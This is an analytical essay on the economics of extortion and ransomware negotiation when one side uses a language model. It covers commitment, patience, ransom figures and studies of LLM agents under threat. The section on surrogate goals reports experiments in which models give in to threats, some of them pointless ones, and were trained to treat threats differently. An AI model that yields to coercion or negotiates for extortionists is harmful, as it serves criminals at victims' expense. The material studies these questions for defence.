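# Extortion and hostile bargaining when one side uses a language model to negotiate

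## How extortion works as a negotiation, and what a language model can take over

Extortion is a demand for money or some other concession under threat of harm. The first threat usually starts a negotiation. The target asks for proof or time and offers less, and the extortionist lowers the demand or holds firm. The talks end with a payment or with nothing. Economists analyse these exchanges with the same tools they use for wage talks and house sales.

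A language model, the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of the negotiating. It can summarise a long chat, suggest a counteroffer, criticise a draft, or carry on the conversation by itself. Extortionists, their targets and police negotiators can all use one, and some extortionists already have. The effect on who pays, how much they pay and how often talks collapse is not obvious, because skill with words is only one source of bargaining power and perhaps not the main one.

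Most of the data come from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can sell the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some skip the encryption and rely on that threat alone, which is called data extortion. According to Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, the average payment rose from about $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, which examines whether victims negotiate badly. Kidnap for ransom has a similar structure. In a siege or hostage-taking, the demand may be for safe passage or a hearing, and police negotiate. Hostile commercial and legal talks also count as extortion here when one side threatens damage mainly to extract a payment, though they are hard to separate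 from ordinary hard bargaining.

### What sets extortion apart from a sale

As a working definition, extortion is an offer to withhold a harm in exchange for payment, where the extortionist created or threatened the harm in order to get paid. The target would rather never have met the extortionist, and neither of them can enforce the deal.

The philosopher Robert Nozick contrasted extortion with a sale in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A buyer is better off because the seller exists, while someone who pays not to be harmed is no better off than if the other party had never come near them. This test alone would also cover a neighbour who plans an ugly building on his own land, since he too makes the people next door worse off. Yet if he really wants the building, they gain something by paying him to give it up. Nozick therefore added a second condition, that the neighbour drew up the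 plan only to be paid for dropping it. In that case, if everyone knew that such deals were impossible, he would never have made the plan, and the person who would have paid would lose nothing.

Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud, and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, accepts the two conditions as an account of unproductive exchange but denies that they matter morally. He thinks a libertarian should ask only whether the exchange is fraudulent. His objection is about which deals the law should ban, so the conditions still describe a gang that encrypts files because it hopes to sell the key.

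Stolen data are a less clear case, since a gang may have another buyer for them and so a reason of its own to carry out the threat. In a similar case, Nozick thought that an author who finds a person's secret while researching a book may charge that person for leaving it out, but only as much as the author would lose in royalties. He did not think a racketeer may charge in the same way, because what the racketeer threatens is wrong whether or not anyone pays to stop it. By the same reasoning, a gang may not charge for withholding stolen records, because selling them would be wrong anyway.

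Many extortionate threats are weak because the threatener would rather not carry them out, as the economist Thomas Schelling noted in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A kidnapper who kills the hostage destroys the only thing he had to sell, so the family has some reason to doubt that he would do it. Promises are no easier to believe. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise to stay silent, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

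*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models a ransom deal that no court can enforce. In the model, the attacker moves last, after the victim has paid. Restoring the files takes slightly more effort than deleting them, so an attacker with no reputation to protect deletes them. The victim foresees this and refuses to pay. If future victims can learn how the attacker behaved, however, honouring the deal protects the attacker's later income, and paying becomes rational as long as the ransom is below both the value of the data and what the victim can afford.

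Real gangs seem to behave as if their reputation matters. Meurs and colleagues studied 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using police records and the files of an incident-response firm, which helps victims recover. Of the 119 victims who paid, 3 never received a decryption key, 8 received one that came late or worked badly, and at least 9 faced a demand for more money. The failures with keys are probably undercounted. Victims can notice those failures, but nobody outside the gang can check whether it has kept a copy of the data. *Ransomware Negotiation Scenarios*, by the security company Trend Micro, draws on victims' chats with five ransomware groups and mentions cases in which the criminals agreed a price and published the data anyway.

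### A ransom worked through in numbers

Suppose a gang has encrypted a firm's files and copied its customer records. The firm expects to lose 1,000,000 if it refuses to pay. If it pays, it still expects to lose 200,000 from the interruption and clean-up, on top of the ransom. If the talks fail, the gang can sell the records elsewhere for 50,000. The figures are invented, and the currency does not matter.

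Each side's *no-deal outcome* is what it gets without an agreement: the firm loses 1,000,000 and the gang gains 50,000. This determines each side's *reservation value*, the worst terms it would still prefer to no deal. If the firm pays, it still loses 200,000 on top of the ransom, so it should pay at most 1,000,000 − 200,000 = 800,000. The gang should accept nothing below 50,000. The range between these two figures is the *zone of agreement*, and its width, 750,000, is the *surplus*, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. An equal split gives each side 375,000, which makes the ransom 50,000 + 375,000 = 425,000.

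| | No deal | Deal at 425,000 | Gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | loses 1,000,000 | loses 625,000 | 375,000 |
| Extortionist | gains 50,000 | gains 425,000 | 375,000 |

The surplus is the gain from the deal relative to a situation in which the attack has already happened. Nozick would instead compare the deal with a world without the gang. By that measure, the firm is 625,000 worse off and the gang only 425,000 better off, so 200,000 is wasted.

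Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a legal counterpart to the ransom, in which an owner will sell a house for £50,000 or more and a buyer will pay up to £70,000. If the two are equally impatient, they will probably settle at £60,000, which splits the gain equally. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that the two classic theories justify the equal split in different ways. John Nash derived it in 1950 from conditions that a reasonable solution should satisfy, and Ariel Rubinstein derived it in 1982 from a game in which the sides take turns making offers. Rasmusen adds a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness always brings some risk that the talks fail. Equally matched sides again get equal shares, while a side that is more afraid of risk gets less.

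Still, 425,000 is a benchmark rather than a forecast. Schelling objected that at any price inside the zone, at least one side would accept a worse one if it had to, and the other side knows it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. The actual price depends on what each side can make the other believe.

What happens if the talks fail matters as much as anything said in them. If the firm had working backups, so that refusal would cost it 500,000, it should pay at most 300,000, and the equal split would fall to 175,000. If refusal would cost only 240,000, it should pay at most 40,000. The gang would then make more by selling the records, so there would be no zone of agreement. As expected, Meurs and colleagues found that victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate and less likely to pay, while partial backups had no such effect.

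Distrust also lowers the most the firm should pay. Suppose the firm thinks the gang will keep its word with probability *q*, and that if it pays and the gang cheats, it loses the full 1,000,000 on top of the ransom. Paying then saves 800,000 only with probability *q*, so the firm should offer at most *q* × 800,000. At *q* = 0.9 that is 720,000, and a gang that could prove it would keep its word could charge up to 80,000 more.

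*Breakdown* means that the talks end without a deal although a zone of agreement exists. In the cases that Meurs and colleagues collected, 362 of the 481 victims did not pay, but it is hard to count how many of these were breakdowns because the records do not show reservation values. Some victims had good backups and nothing worth buying, while others may have walked away from terms that would have suited both sides. The distinction matters for judging AI, because helping a firm see that it need not pay is quite different from wrecking a deal over a hostage's release.

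### What the model does, and for whom

The *principal* is the party on whose behalf someone negotiates. A model can do more or less of the negotiating for its principal, and *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles. An *advisor* proposes a move, which the user can accept, change or ignore. A *coach* comments on the user's draft of a move before it goes out. A *delegate* chooses and makes the move, and the user can read its reasons but cannot stop it. For the firm in the example, an advisor might recommend a counteroffer, a coach might point out that a draft reply reveals how badly the firm needs its files, and a delegate would answer the gang directly.

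Zhu and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an advisor, a coach or a delegate, all running on the same Google model. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the advisor again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. Nobody in the game threatened anyone, so these figures are better evidence of how much control people like to keep than of what happens under duress.

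Targets and their negotiators would mostly want help with preparation. *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024) describes a related but legitimate kind of negotiation, over access for aid in conflict zones. GPT-4 filled in standard analysis templates for two real, anonymised cases, and its summaries were comparable to experts'. The negotiators worried about confidentiality. A firm under extortion has more reason to worry, because a useful advisor would ask for the figure it most needs to hide.

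Police can also use models to train officers before any crisis begins, in which case the model never speaks to a hostage-taker. *DeEscalWild* (2026) presents a dataset of 1,500 police-civilian encounters, filtered from 5,000 online videos, for training small models to run scenarios in which officers practice calming someone down.

Language models may appeal to extortionists mainly as cheap labour. Meurs and colleagues reason that negotiating takes an attacker time and expertise, so it is worthwhile only with victims who are likely to yield a large ransom. Others get a low fixed price and no discussion. A competent model would reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. If this reasoning is right, more small victims would face a negotiator, whether or not the model bargains better than a person.

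### Five places where a model could change the result

*Commitment* means giving up the ability to back down, in a way the other side can see and believe. If the gang could bind itself to accept nothing under 790,000, the firm would still save 10,000 by paying. If the firm could bind itself to pay no more than 60,000, the gang would still do better than by selling the records. If both sides bind themselves, the talks break down and the whole surplus is lost. Schelling pointed out that an agent with instructions nobody can change in time may provide such a commitment. A model might serve as that agent, but the other side might assume that its principal can rewrite the instructions in a minute.

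*Patience* helps because the side in less of a hurry can wait for better terms. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the victim's losses grow during the talks, so a payment saves less each day. If the firm's avoidable loss starts at 800,000 and falls by 20,000 a day, after ten days it should pay at most 600,000. Delay therefore hurts the firm but also reduces what the gang can collect. Meurs and colleagues found that longer negotiations were associated with more discount offers and fewer payments. A language model can make the talks cheaper and less exhausting, but it doesn't reduce the losses from the idle factory.

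The worked example also assumed that all parties know one another's limits, which is never true. If the gang wrongly believes that the firm would pay 1,200,000 and holds out for 900,000, the talks fail despite a wide zone of agreement. In the chats that Trend Micro read, criminals defended their prices by citing the victim's bank balance or insurance policy, so such information already shapes demands. A model could help an extortionist estimate a target's limit, or help a target avoid revealing it. Better information could both raise ransoms and make failed talks rarer.

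*Talk* is what the parties say and how they say it, apart from the offers themselves. Meurs and colleagues examined 237 ransomware chats. None of the 43 victims whose chats ended within ten messages paid, while about 45% of those who exchanged more than a hundred messages did. This does not show that talking leads victims to pay, because a victim who has decided to refuse has little reason to keep writing. In a siege, where fear or anger may drive the person making demands more than calculation does, how the parties talk plausibly matters more.

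*Skill* is the ability to find and make good moves from whatever position one has, and it is what people would most naturally expect a model to provide. Hired human experts are a rough comparison. In data from Meurs and colleagues, using an incident-response firm was associated with a higher chance of getting a discount, but not with a larger discount, and the companies that can afford such help differ from the rest in other ways. Schelling doubted that cleverness is always an advantage. He observed that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is, and that a party that cannot understand a threat is hard to threaten.

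## Commitment: does a machine make a threat or a refusal more believable?

Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain more by giving up an option than by keeping it. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would bring his total cost to over $21,000, so he would rather go without the house. Once the seller learns of the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

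The argument has four premises:

1. The other side still prefers the one-sided deal to no deal. If the seller is angry enough to withhold the house out of spite, the buyer has only trapped himself.
2. The committed side cannot back down, or would lose more by backing down than by walking away. The bet fails here if the seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel it.
3. The other side knows about the commitment and understands it. A secret bet costs the buyer his flexibility and gains him nothing.
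4. The other side has not already committed itself to something incompatible. If the seller had made a similar bet on $19,000, there would be no sale.

If all four hold, the last real decision falls to the seller, and she does best by choosing what the buyer wants.

An agent with fixed instructions can replace the bet. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, she gains nothing by arguing with the agent. Schelling also described agents with their own reasons to hold firm. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

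### The kidnapper's problem

An extortionist has to convince the target that he will do harm if he gets nothing and that he will turn down a smaller payment. A kidnapper has trouble making the threat of harm believable, because killing the hostage gains him nothing once the family has refused.

A reputation to protect can make a threat or refusal more believable. A kidnapper who expects to kidnap again may carry out the threat so that later families take him seriously. Schelling noted that this gives an advantage to the side with many other negotiations. A ransomware gang can argue that a discount for one victim would cost it money with the next, while a firm that expects only one attack has no such argument. But this works only if the talks become public, because otherwise later victims never learn whether the gang held to its price.

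Apparent irrationality can also make a threat more believable. In Schelling's illustration, a man at the door threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Selten (1976) modeled this idea formally in *A simple game model of kidnapping*. The kidnapper names a ransom, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper either accepts it or kills the hostage. Killing never improves his position, but Selten assumed that he would do it anyway with some positive probability. That possibility gives the family a reason to pay.

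Ransomware gangs have less trouble making the threat itself believable. They lose nothing by leaving files locked, and they may be able to sell stolen data. *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* compares gangs that only encrypt files, gangs that threaten to publish the data, and a hypothetical kind that would sell it. In the worked example, the gang can sell the firm's records for 50,000, so the firm has no reason to doubt that it would. But the firm can still doubt that the gang would settle for 50,000 when a ransom of 425,000 is available.

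### How sure the target must be

Suppose the gang's agent demands 700,000 and claims it cannot go lower. If the claim is false, further bargaining would lead to the equal split at 425,000. If it is true, refusing the demand ends the talks.

The firm should pay at most 800,000, so accepting the demand gains it 100,000 compared with no deal. Refusing gains it 375,000 if the claim is false and nothing if the claim is true. Let *p* be the probability, in the firm's eyes, that the claim is true. Ignoring delay, the firm should give in only if 100,000 is at least 375,000 × (1 − *p*), which means that *p* must be at least 73%. Larger demands need more belief:

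| Demand | Firm's gain if it accepts | Lowest *p* at which it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 300,000 | 20% |
| 600,000 | 200,000 | 47% |
| 700,000 | 100,000 | 73% |
| 790,000 | 10,000 | 97% |

The most the gang can get with a take-it-or-leave-it claim is 425,000 + 375,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability the firm gives to the agent being unable to change its demand. Each ten-percentage-point increase in *p* raises that maximum by 37,500. If the agent really cannot change its demand but the firm puts the probability at only 50%, the firm refuses to pay the 700,000, the gang sells the records for 50,000, and each side loses the 375,000 it would have gained from an ordinary settlement.

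Gangs do offer discounts, as Meurs and colleagues found, so one that claims it never moves needs some further evidence.

### Pretending to be stubborn

If the claim reliably worked, every gang would make it, and targets would stop believing it. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models how much bluffing can achieve when both sides understand this. In the model, a bargainer has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning he always demands the same share and rejects anything less. Everyone else is rational but can imitate an obstinate bargainer. After the opening demands, each side waits for the other to give in. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems that it is obstinate.

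A side is stronger in this contest if its opponent initially thought it more likely to be obstinate, and if its opponent is more impatient. It is weaker the more it demands, because a greedy demand leaves the opponent little to gain by conceding and so little to lose by waiting. A rational bluffer can then hold out for a long time too, so holding out is poor evidence of obstinacy.

The effect can be large. Suppose the gang insists on 700,000 while the firm insists on 425,000, the two are equally patient, and each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is obstinate. The firm would gain 100,000 if it gave in, and the gang would gain 375,000 if it gave in instead. In Abreu and Gul's formulas, the gang then concedes over time at only 100/375 of the firm's rate, so its reputation for obstinacy grows too slowly. To make up for this, a bluffing gang must concede at the very start with a probability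 of about 89%, which is 1 minus 0.05 raised to the power 1 − 100/375. If delay reduced the firm's value four times as fast as the gang's, the gang would have the advantage.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types into a bargaining game. As predicted, other participants imitated them. A few truly inflexible machines could likewise make bluffs by flexible ones more believable. But outside options can cancel the effect of obstinate types, according to a result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel that Dutta (2011) cites in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. A target with a good alternative can leave instead of waiting to find out whether the other side is bluffing.

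### When both sides commit

Schelling's fourth premise fails if the target commits itself too. According to Dutta, Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first formal analysis of such rival commitments. In the model, each side makes a demand without knowing whether it will be able to back down. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns what backing down would cost it. In the simplest case, the cost is either zero or more than the whole surplus. If both sides face the high cost, they cannot reach a deal.

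The trouble is that each side may still want to take the risk. Suppose that an attempt by either party to commit itself to nearly the whole 750,000 surplus has a 40% chance of holding, and that parties who are free to move split the surplus equally. Their average gains, compared with no deal, are then:

| | Firm does not try to commit | Firm tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Gang does not try | 375,000 each | gang 225,000, firm 525,000 |
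| Gang tries | gang 525,000, firm 225,000 | 315,000 each |

Each side gains by trying to commit, whatever the other does. When both try, the talks break down 16% of the time, and the two sides together lose an average of 120,000.

Dutta found that the risk of breakdown can disappear if the penalty for backing down can take any value in a range and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedier demand makes it harder for the other side to concede, which discourages both from asking for too much. This may describe politicians, whose penalty for retreating depends on public opinion and shows up in polls. Either somebody can change the instructions given to software or nobody can, so they are probably closer to the all-or-nothing case, in which breakdown remains possible.

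Schelling also imagined parties who bargain by letter, where a commitment binds as soon as its author signs it. Both may commit to incompatible terms before either letter arrives. Two principals who write fixed instructions for their AI agents before the talks begin would run the same risk. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated meeting times, and the losses from talks that ended without a deal largely offset the gains from coercion.

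### Instructions that the other side cannot see

Schelling's board could show the seller its resolution. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, later examined how this kind of visibility matters by studying games in which everyone knows what the players have agreed with their agents. They showed that any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only equilibrium. Visible instructions can therefore support cooperation as well as extortion.

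Secret instructions are a much weaker form of commitment. Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that they cannot serve as a commitment if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences and that some contract would solve the usual problems between them. The opponent then has no reason to expect the agent to act differently from the principal. Katz noted that these conditions often fail in practice. Contract terms meant to motivate the agent or share risk with him may happen to make him a tougher negotiator.

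Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, raised a further objection. They argue that the decision to hire an agent is a sign that her instructions are tough, even if the other player can't see them. In their example, one player can offer another either $1 or $5 out of $6. The recipient would accept $1, since it is better than nothing. Now suppose the recipient hires an agent who earns her fee only if she rejects the low offer or accepts the high one. If the other player can see this contract, he offers $5. If he sees only that there is an agent, he might suppose that she will accept anything. But the recipient would have no reason to pay for an agent who does what he would have done himself. The argument assumes that hiring costs something and that nobody can renegotiate the contract once the game has begun.

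### A language model as the agent

In ordinary use, a language model with a price limit in its prompt, the text that tells it what to do, is a poor substitute for Schelling's agent, because the principal can rewrite the prompt during the talks or take over the conversation himself. He may be reading the conversation as it happens, whereas the directors in Schelling's example were out of reach for months.

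The other side also cannot inspect the prompt. A model's statement that it has been ordered never to go below 700,000 may be true, but a model without that order can produce the same statement. Koçkesen and Ok's argument does not help much, because it depends on delegation being costly. An extortionist may use a model because it is cheap and saves him work, so the target can infer little about its instructions from its use. Their argument also assumes that the instructions will not be renegotiated, but a prompt is easy to rewrite.

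Even if no one could change the prompt, the other side might still argue the model out of its position. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can sometimes undo an opponent's commitment by showing that it does not apply, or by making it unclear what would count as keeping it. An agent who cannot follow the argument is less vulnerable to this than one who engages with it.

Some evidence suggests that language models can respond erratically to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) gave models scenarios in which somebody threatened the user. In preliminary tests, even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to a harmful one. Other models seemed never to give in to any threat. The experiments used models from the GPT-3.5,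 GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so they are weak evidence of how firm a current model would be, and they tested models as targets, not as extortionists. Still, an opponent who knew only that a language model was negotiating would have had little basis for predicting whether it would give in.

Fluency may also make a commitment less believable. When a gang names a fixed price and ignores all replies, a small victim has good reason to believe that the price is final. A gang that used a cheap model to answer such victims could tailor its price to each one, but it would lose some of this credibility.

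A machine could still make a believable commitment, but only if its principal gave up the power to intervene and let the other side verify this. Legitimate businesses can use auditors, courts and public contracts to do this. Extortionists who need to stay anonymous have fewer ways to prove anything about themselves, so for now a claim that "the system won't allow it" deserves little more belief than the same claim from a person.

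### Rules against paying

Targets can commit themselves too. Schelling wrote that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate." He mentioned time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. These work because a robber can learn in advance that threatening the employee is useless. The extortionist must learn of the refusal before committing himself to the threat, because otherwise it may lead to the harm that both sides wanted to avoid.

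Suppose the firm in the worked example adopts a rule never to pay. Once an attack has happened, keeping the rule costs the firm 375,000 more than settling at 425,000, so the rule can save money only by preventing attacks. If an attack costs the gang 100,000 to carry out, and the gang expects the firm to break its rule with probability *s*, the gang's expected income is 50,000 from the records plus 375,000 × *s*. The attack is worthwhile if *s* is above about 13%. The rule would fail to deter the gang even if the gang thought the firm was 80% likely to keep it.

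Even a perfect rule would not prevent every theft, because the gang can resell the records. If an attack cost the gang less than 50,000, it would still steal them. But it would have no reason to encrypt the files, so the firm would avoid that part of the damage.

A company's own rule against paying is easy to doubt because the directors who adopted it can suspend it when the factory stops, or pay in secret. A legal ban does better on Schelling's test because it is public, in force before the attack, and beyond the directors' power to repeal. Penalties for paying also change the directors' incentives, much as the bet changed the house buyer's. But after an attack, the gang and the company would both gain from evading the ban. In the example, a hidden deal is worth 750,000 to them together, before any penalty. Weak enforcement, or exceptions that a desperate target can hope to use, would give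 the gang a reason to keep trying.

A ban on paying ransom harms the people it fails to protect. Schelling suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper had nobody to ask for money. If kidnappers knew about the law and believed it would be enforced, there would be fewer kidnappings, but a family whose relative had already been taken could no longer buy the hostage's release.

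Letting a language model deliver the refusal adds little to any of these rules, because their credibility depends on who can release the money. A model without access to the firm's accounts is like the driver who can't open the lock, but the gang will ask to speak to somebody who does have access.

### Surrogate goals

A target that refuses every demand still suffers if the extortionist carries out the threat. Oesterheld and colleagues examined a commitment meant to reduce this harm. The principal gives its agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal meant to lead extortionists to threaten something the principal does not care about. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her buying the advertisements. Alice can now threaten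 to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed.

A surrogate goal works only if the substitute threat is no worse for Alice than the original one and she believes that Bob's agent really treats the two alike. She has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a rule against giving in, because the surrogate goal takes nothing away from her. Bob also does not need to work out how strong his bargaining position is.

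The researchers tried four ways of giving language models such a goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea. Another was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The other two split the task into steps. A model decided whether a scenario contained a substitute threat, rewrote any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. One of these two methods used a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

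The researchers tested the methods on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. It threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or, in the substitute version, to burn the same amount. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the substitute threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. A perfect method would make the two rates equal.

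Fine-tuning came closest, the step-by-step methods were nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The results for GPT-3.5, the weakest model, are less informative because it often refused to rewrite threats, which left only 55 usable scenarios for the step-by-step method.

A surrogate goal should also not change the agent's other behaviour. Bob would not want his agent to spend money stopping an artist from burning banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making such a threat, the step-by-step methods changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The step-by-step methods also had little or no effect on scores in general ability tests, so Oesterheld and colleagues preferred them overall.

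These experiments show that a model can learn to treat two threats alike, at least when its only choices are to give in or refuse. They did not test whether a threatener would believe that the model will do so. Credibility is a serious obstacle because Bob would be tempted to override his agent and refuse once Alice threatens only to burn her own money. If he can rewrite the agent's prompt, Alice has reason to keep threatening him with the advertisements instead.

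Even if Alice trusts the agent, she has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal, since both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice then failed to notice the surrogate goal, he would have changed his agent's response to a real threat for no benefit. Realistic threats can also be hard to translate into surrogate ones. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a target may be able to counter a hostile advertising campaign with its own advertisements, and it is unclear what the matching response to burning money would be.

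Surrogate goals fit the ransomware example especially badly. The gang has already locked the files, and it earns 50,000 by carrying out its threat to sell the records. Burning money would cost the gang something, so it would have no reason to accept that as a substitute. Surrogate goals are better suited to threats like Alice's, where the harm has not yet begun and carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off.

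## Patience: who can afford to wait

A gang that cannot convince anyone its price is final may still get that price if the target cannot tolerate delay. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game of alternating offers shows how much a side gains from being able to wait when neither side can commit to a final price. The side that receives an offer can accept it, or refuse and make its own offer one round later, and the rounds can continue indefinitely.

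Delay makes a deal worth less to both sides. Each side has a *discount factor*, the fraction of a deal's value it keeps if the deal comes one round later, and a more patient side has a higher one. With a discount factor of 0.90, a gain of 100 in the next round is worth 90 now.

### How patience divides the surplus

Let the surplus be 1. The side that proposes first has discount factor *d1*, and the other side has *d2*. Let *x* be the share the first side keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share the second side keeps when it makes the offer.

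1. If the second side refuses the first side's offer, it can get *y* one round later, which is worth *d2* × *y* to it now. The first side offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*.
2. The same reasoning applies when the second side makes the offer, so *y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*).

In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) prove that two rational sides who know each other's discount factors have only one possible agreement, and that they reach it in the first round. They write that "it always pays to be more patient." The threat of delay sets the price, even though no delay occurs.

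In the worked example, the surplus is 750,000 and the gang accepts nothing below 50,000. If the gang makes the first demand, the formula gives these ransoms:

| Gang's discount factor | Firm's discount factor | Gang's share of the surplus | Ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 53% | 445,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69% | 567,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 92% | 738,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 17% | 176,000 |

With equal patience, the gang gets slightly more than half because it moves first. In the other rows, small differences in patience change the price a lot. A gang with a patience of 0.95 collects 567,000 from a firm at 0.90 but only 176,000 from a firm at 0.99.

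A patient gang gets most of the surplus only if it is much more patient than its victim. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) used the same formula to argue that victims gain nothing by bargaining. It reasoned that criminals lose little if a ransom arrives a week or a month late, so their discount factor is close to 1, and the ransom should end up close to the victim's limit however patient the victim is. But under the formula, a gang with a discount factor of 0.99 gets 92% of the surplus from a firm at 0.90, only half from a firm at 0.99, and 9% from a firm at 0.999.

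Gangs do lower their demands. The same paper reports that the security company F-Secure asked the operators of four kinds of ransomware for a lower price. Three of the four offered one, and the average cut was 29%. More recently, Nord Security studied 246 leaked negotiations. The median discount among those that ended in payment was 57%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Ransomware Negotiations Mirror Aggressive Sales Tactics*. These figures are hard to interpret because a gang that expects to bargain can start with an inflated demand.

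Clearer evidence that patience helps in bargaining comes from ordinary trade. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of over 25 million negotiations on eBay, where buyers and sellers also take turns making offers. The study found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

A language model that replies in seconds does not by itself improve its principal's terms, because answering faster does not make the principal more patient. If the gang and the firm exchange offers every minute instead of every few days, each loses less per round, and both discount factors move towards 1. But the ratio between their losses, which determines the split, stays the same. If the gang's discount factor is 0.95 and the firm's is 0.90, making the rounds very short lowers the gang's share from 69% to 67%, because the gang no longer benefits from going first.

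### When the target's losses grow

A discount factor only crudely describes a firm whose systems are down. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) points out that the firm's costs mount during the talks while the attacker has no such running costs, so a long negotiation for a lower ransom can cost the firm more than a quick one for a higher ransom. If the firm loses 20,000 a day, ten more days of talks are worthwhile only if they reduce the ransom by more than 200,000.

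Zhang and colleagues use the firm's limit, which falls as its losses accumulate, instead of discount factors. They find the last day on which a deal still makes sense and work backwards from it.

Suppose the gang and the firm take turns making one offer a day, starting with the gang, and the avoidable loss falls from 800,000 by 20,000 a day. On day 37 the key can save the firm 60,000. On day 38 it can save only 40,000, which is less than the gang would get for the records, so day 37 is the last chance to settle. On that day the gang would demand the full 60,000. On day 36 the firm must also offer 60,000, because the gang can get that much the next day and loses nothing by waiting. On day 35 the gang can ask for 80,000, since settling a day earlier saves the firm 20,000. The price rises by 20,000 for every two days further back, reaching 420,000 on day 1.

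This is almost the equal split of 425,000, although only the firm bears the direct cost of delay. The gang can't take full advantage of its patience because waiting also shrinks the sum it can collect. Zhang and colleagues show that the opening price is generally about half the avoidable loss if the talks could go on for a long time and the losses change slowly from round to round.

That result depends on the losses ending. Suppose instead that the firm loses 20,000 a day for as long as it lacks the key, the key stays worth 800,000 to it however long the talks last, and each day of talks costs the gang 1,000. Binmore and colleagues describe this kind of game, in which each side pays a fixed cost per round. The side with the lower cost gets the whole surplus. Here that is the gang, so the ransom would be 800,000. The same daily loss can therefore cost the firm half the surplus or all of it,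 depending on whether the firm can eventually recover without the gang.

A firm that is rebuilding its systems is better placed to wait, because each day of progress makes the decryption key less valuable. This may help explain why Meurs and colleagues found fewer payments after longer negotiations, though victims who had already decided not to pay could produce the same pattern.

A firm is under much less time pressure when the gang has copied its data but not encrypted it. Its factory still runs, and a week of talks brings little harm beyond worry and lawyers' fees. In *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026), Coveware says encryption is more effective at getting victims to pay, and expects some gangs to return to it now that payment rates are at record lows. Time pressure is probably only part of the reason encryption works better. A decryption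 key also restores something the firm needs, while a promise to delete stolen data is hard to verify.

Some extortionists create time pressure. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* describes Jigsaw, a program that deleted some of the victim's files every hour and the rest after 72 hours. The victim loses more files by waiting, but the deletions also destroy what the extortionist is trying to sell.

### Walking away and sudden breakdown

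Working backups let a firm leave the talks as well as limit its losses. According to Binmore and colleagues, when delay is the only pressure to settle, an alternative that a side can take at any time affects the price only if it is better than the deal that side would otherwise get. In the example with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, the firm pays 567,000. If backups reduced the most it should pay from 800,000 to 700,000, the price would not change, because the firm would still rather pay 567,000 than leave. If they reduced that limit to 300,000, the gang would have to lower its price to 300,000, but no further.

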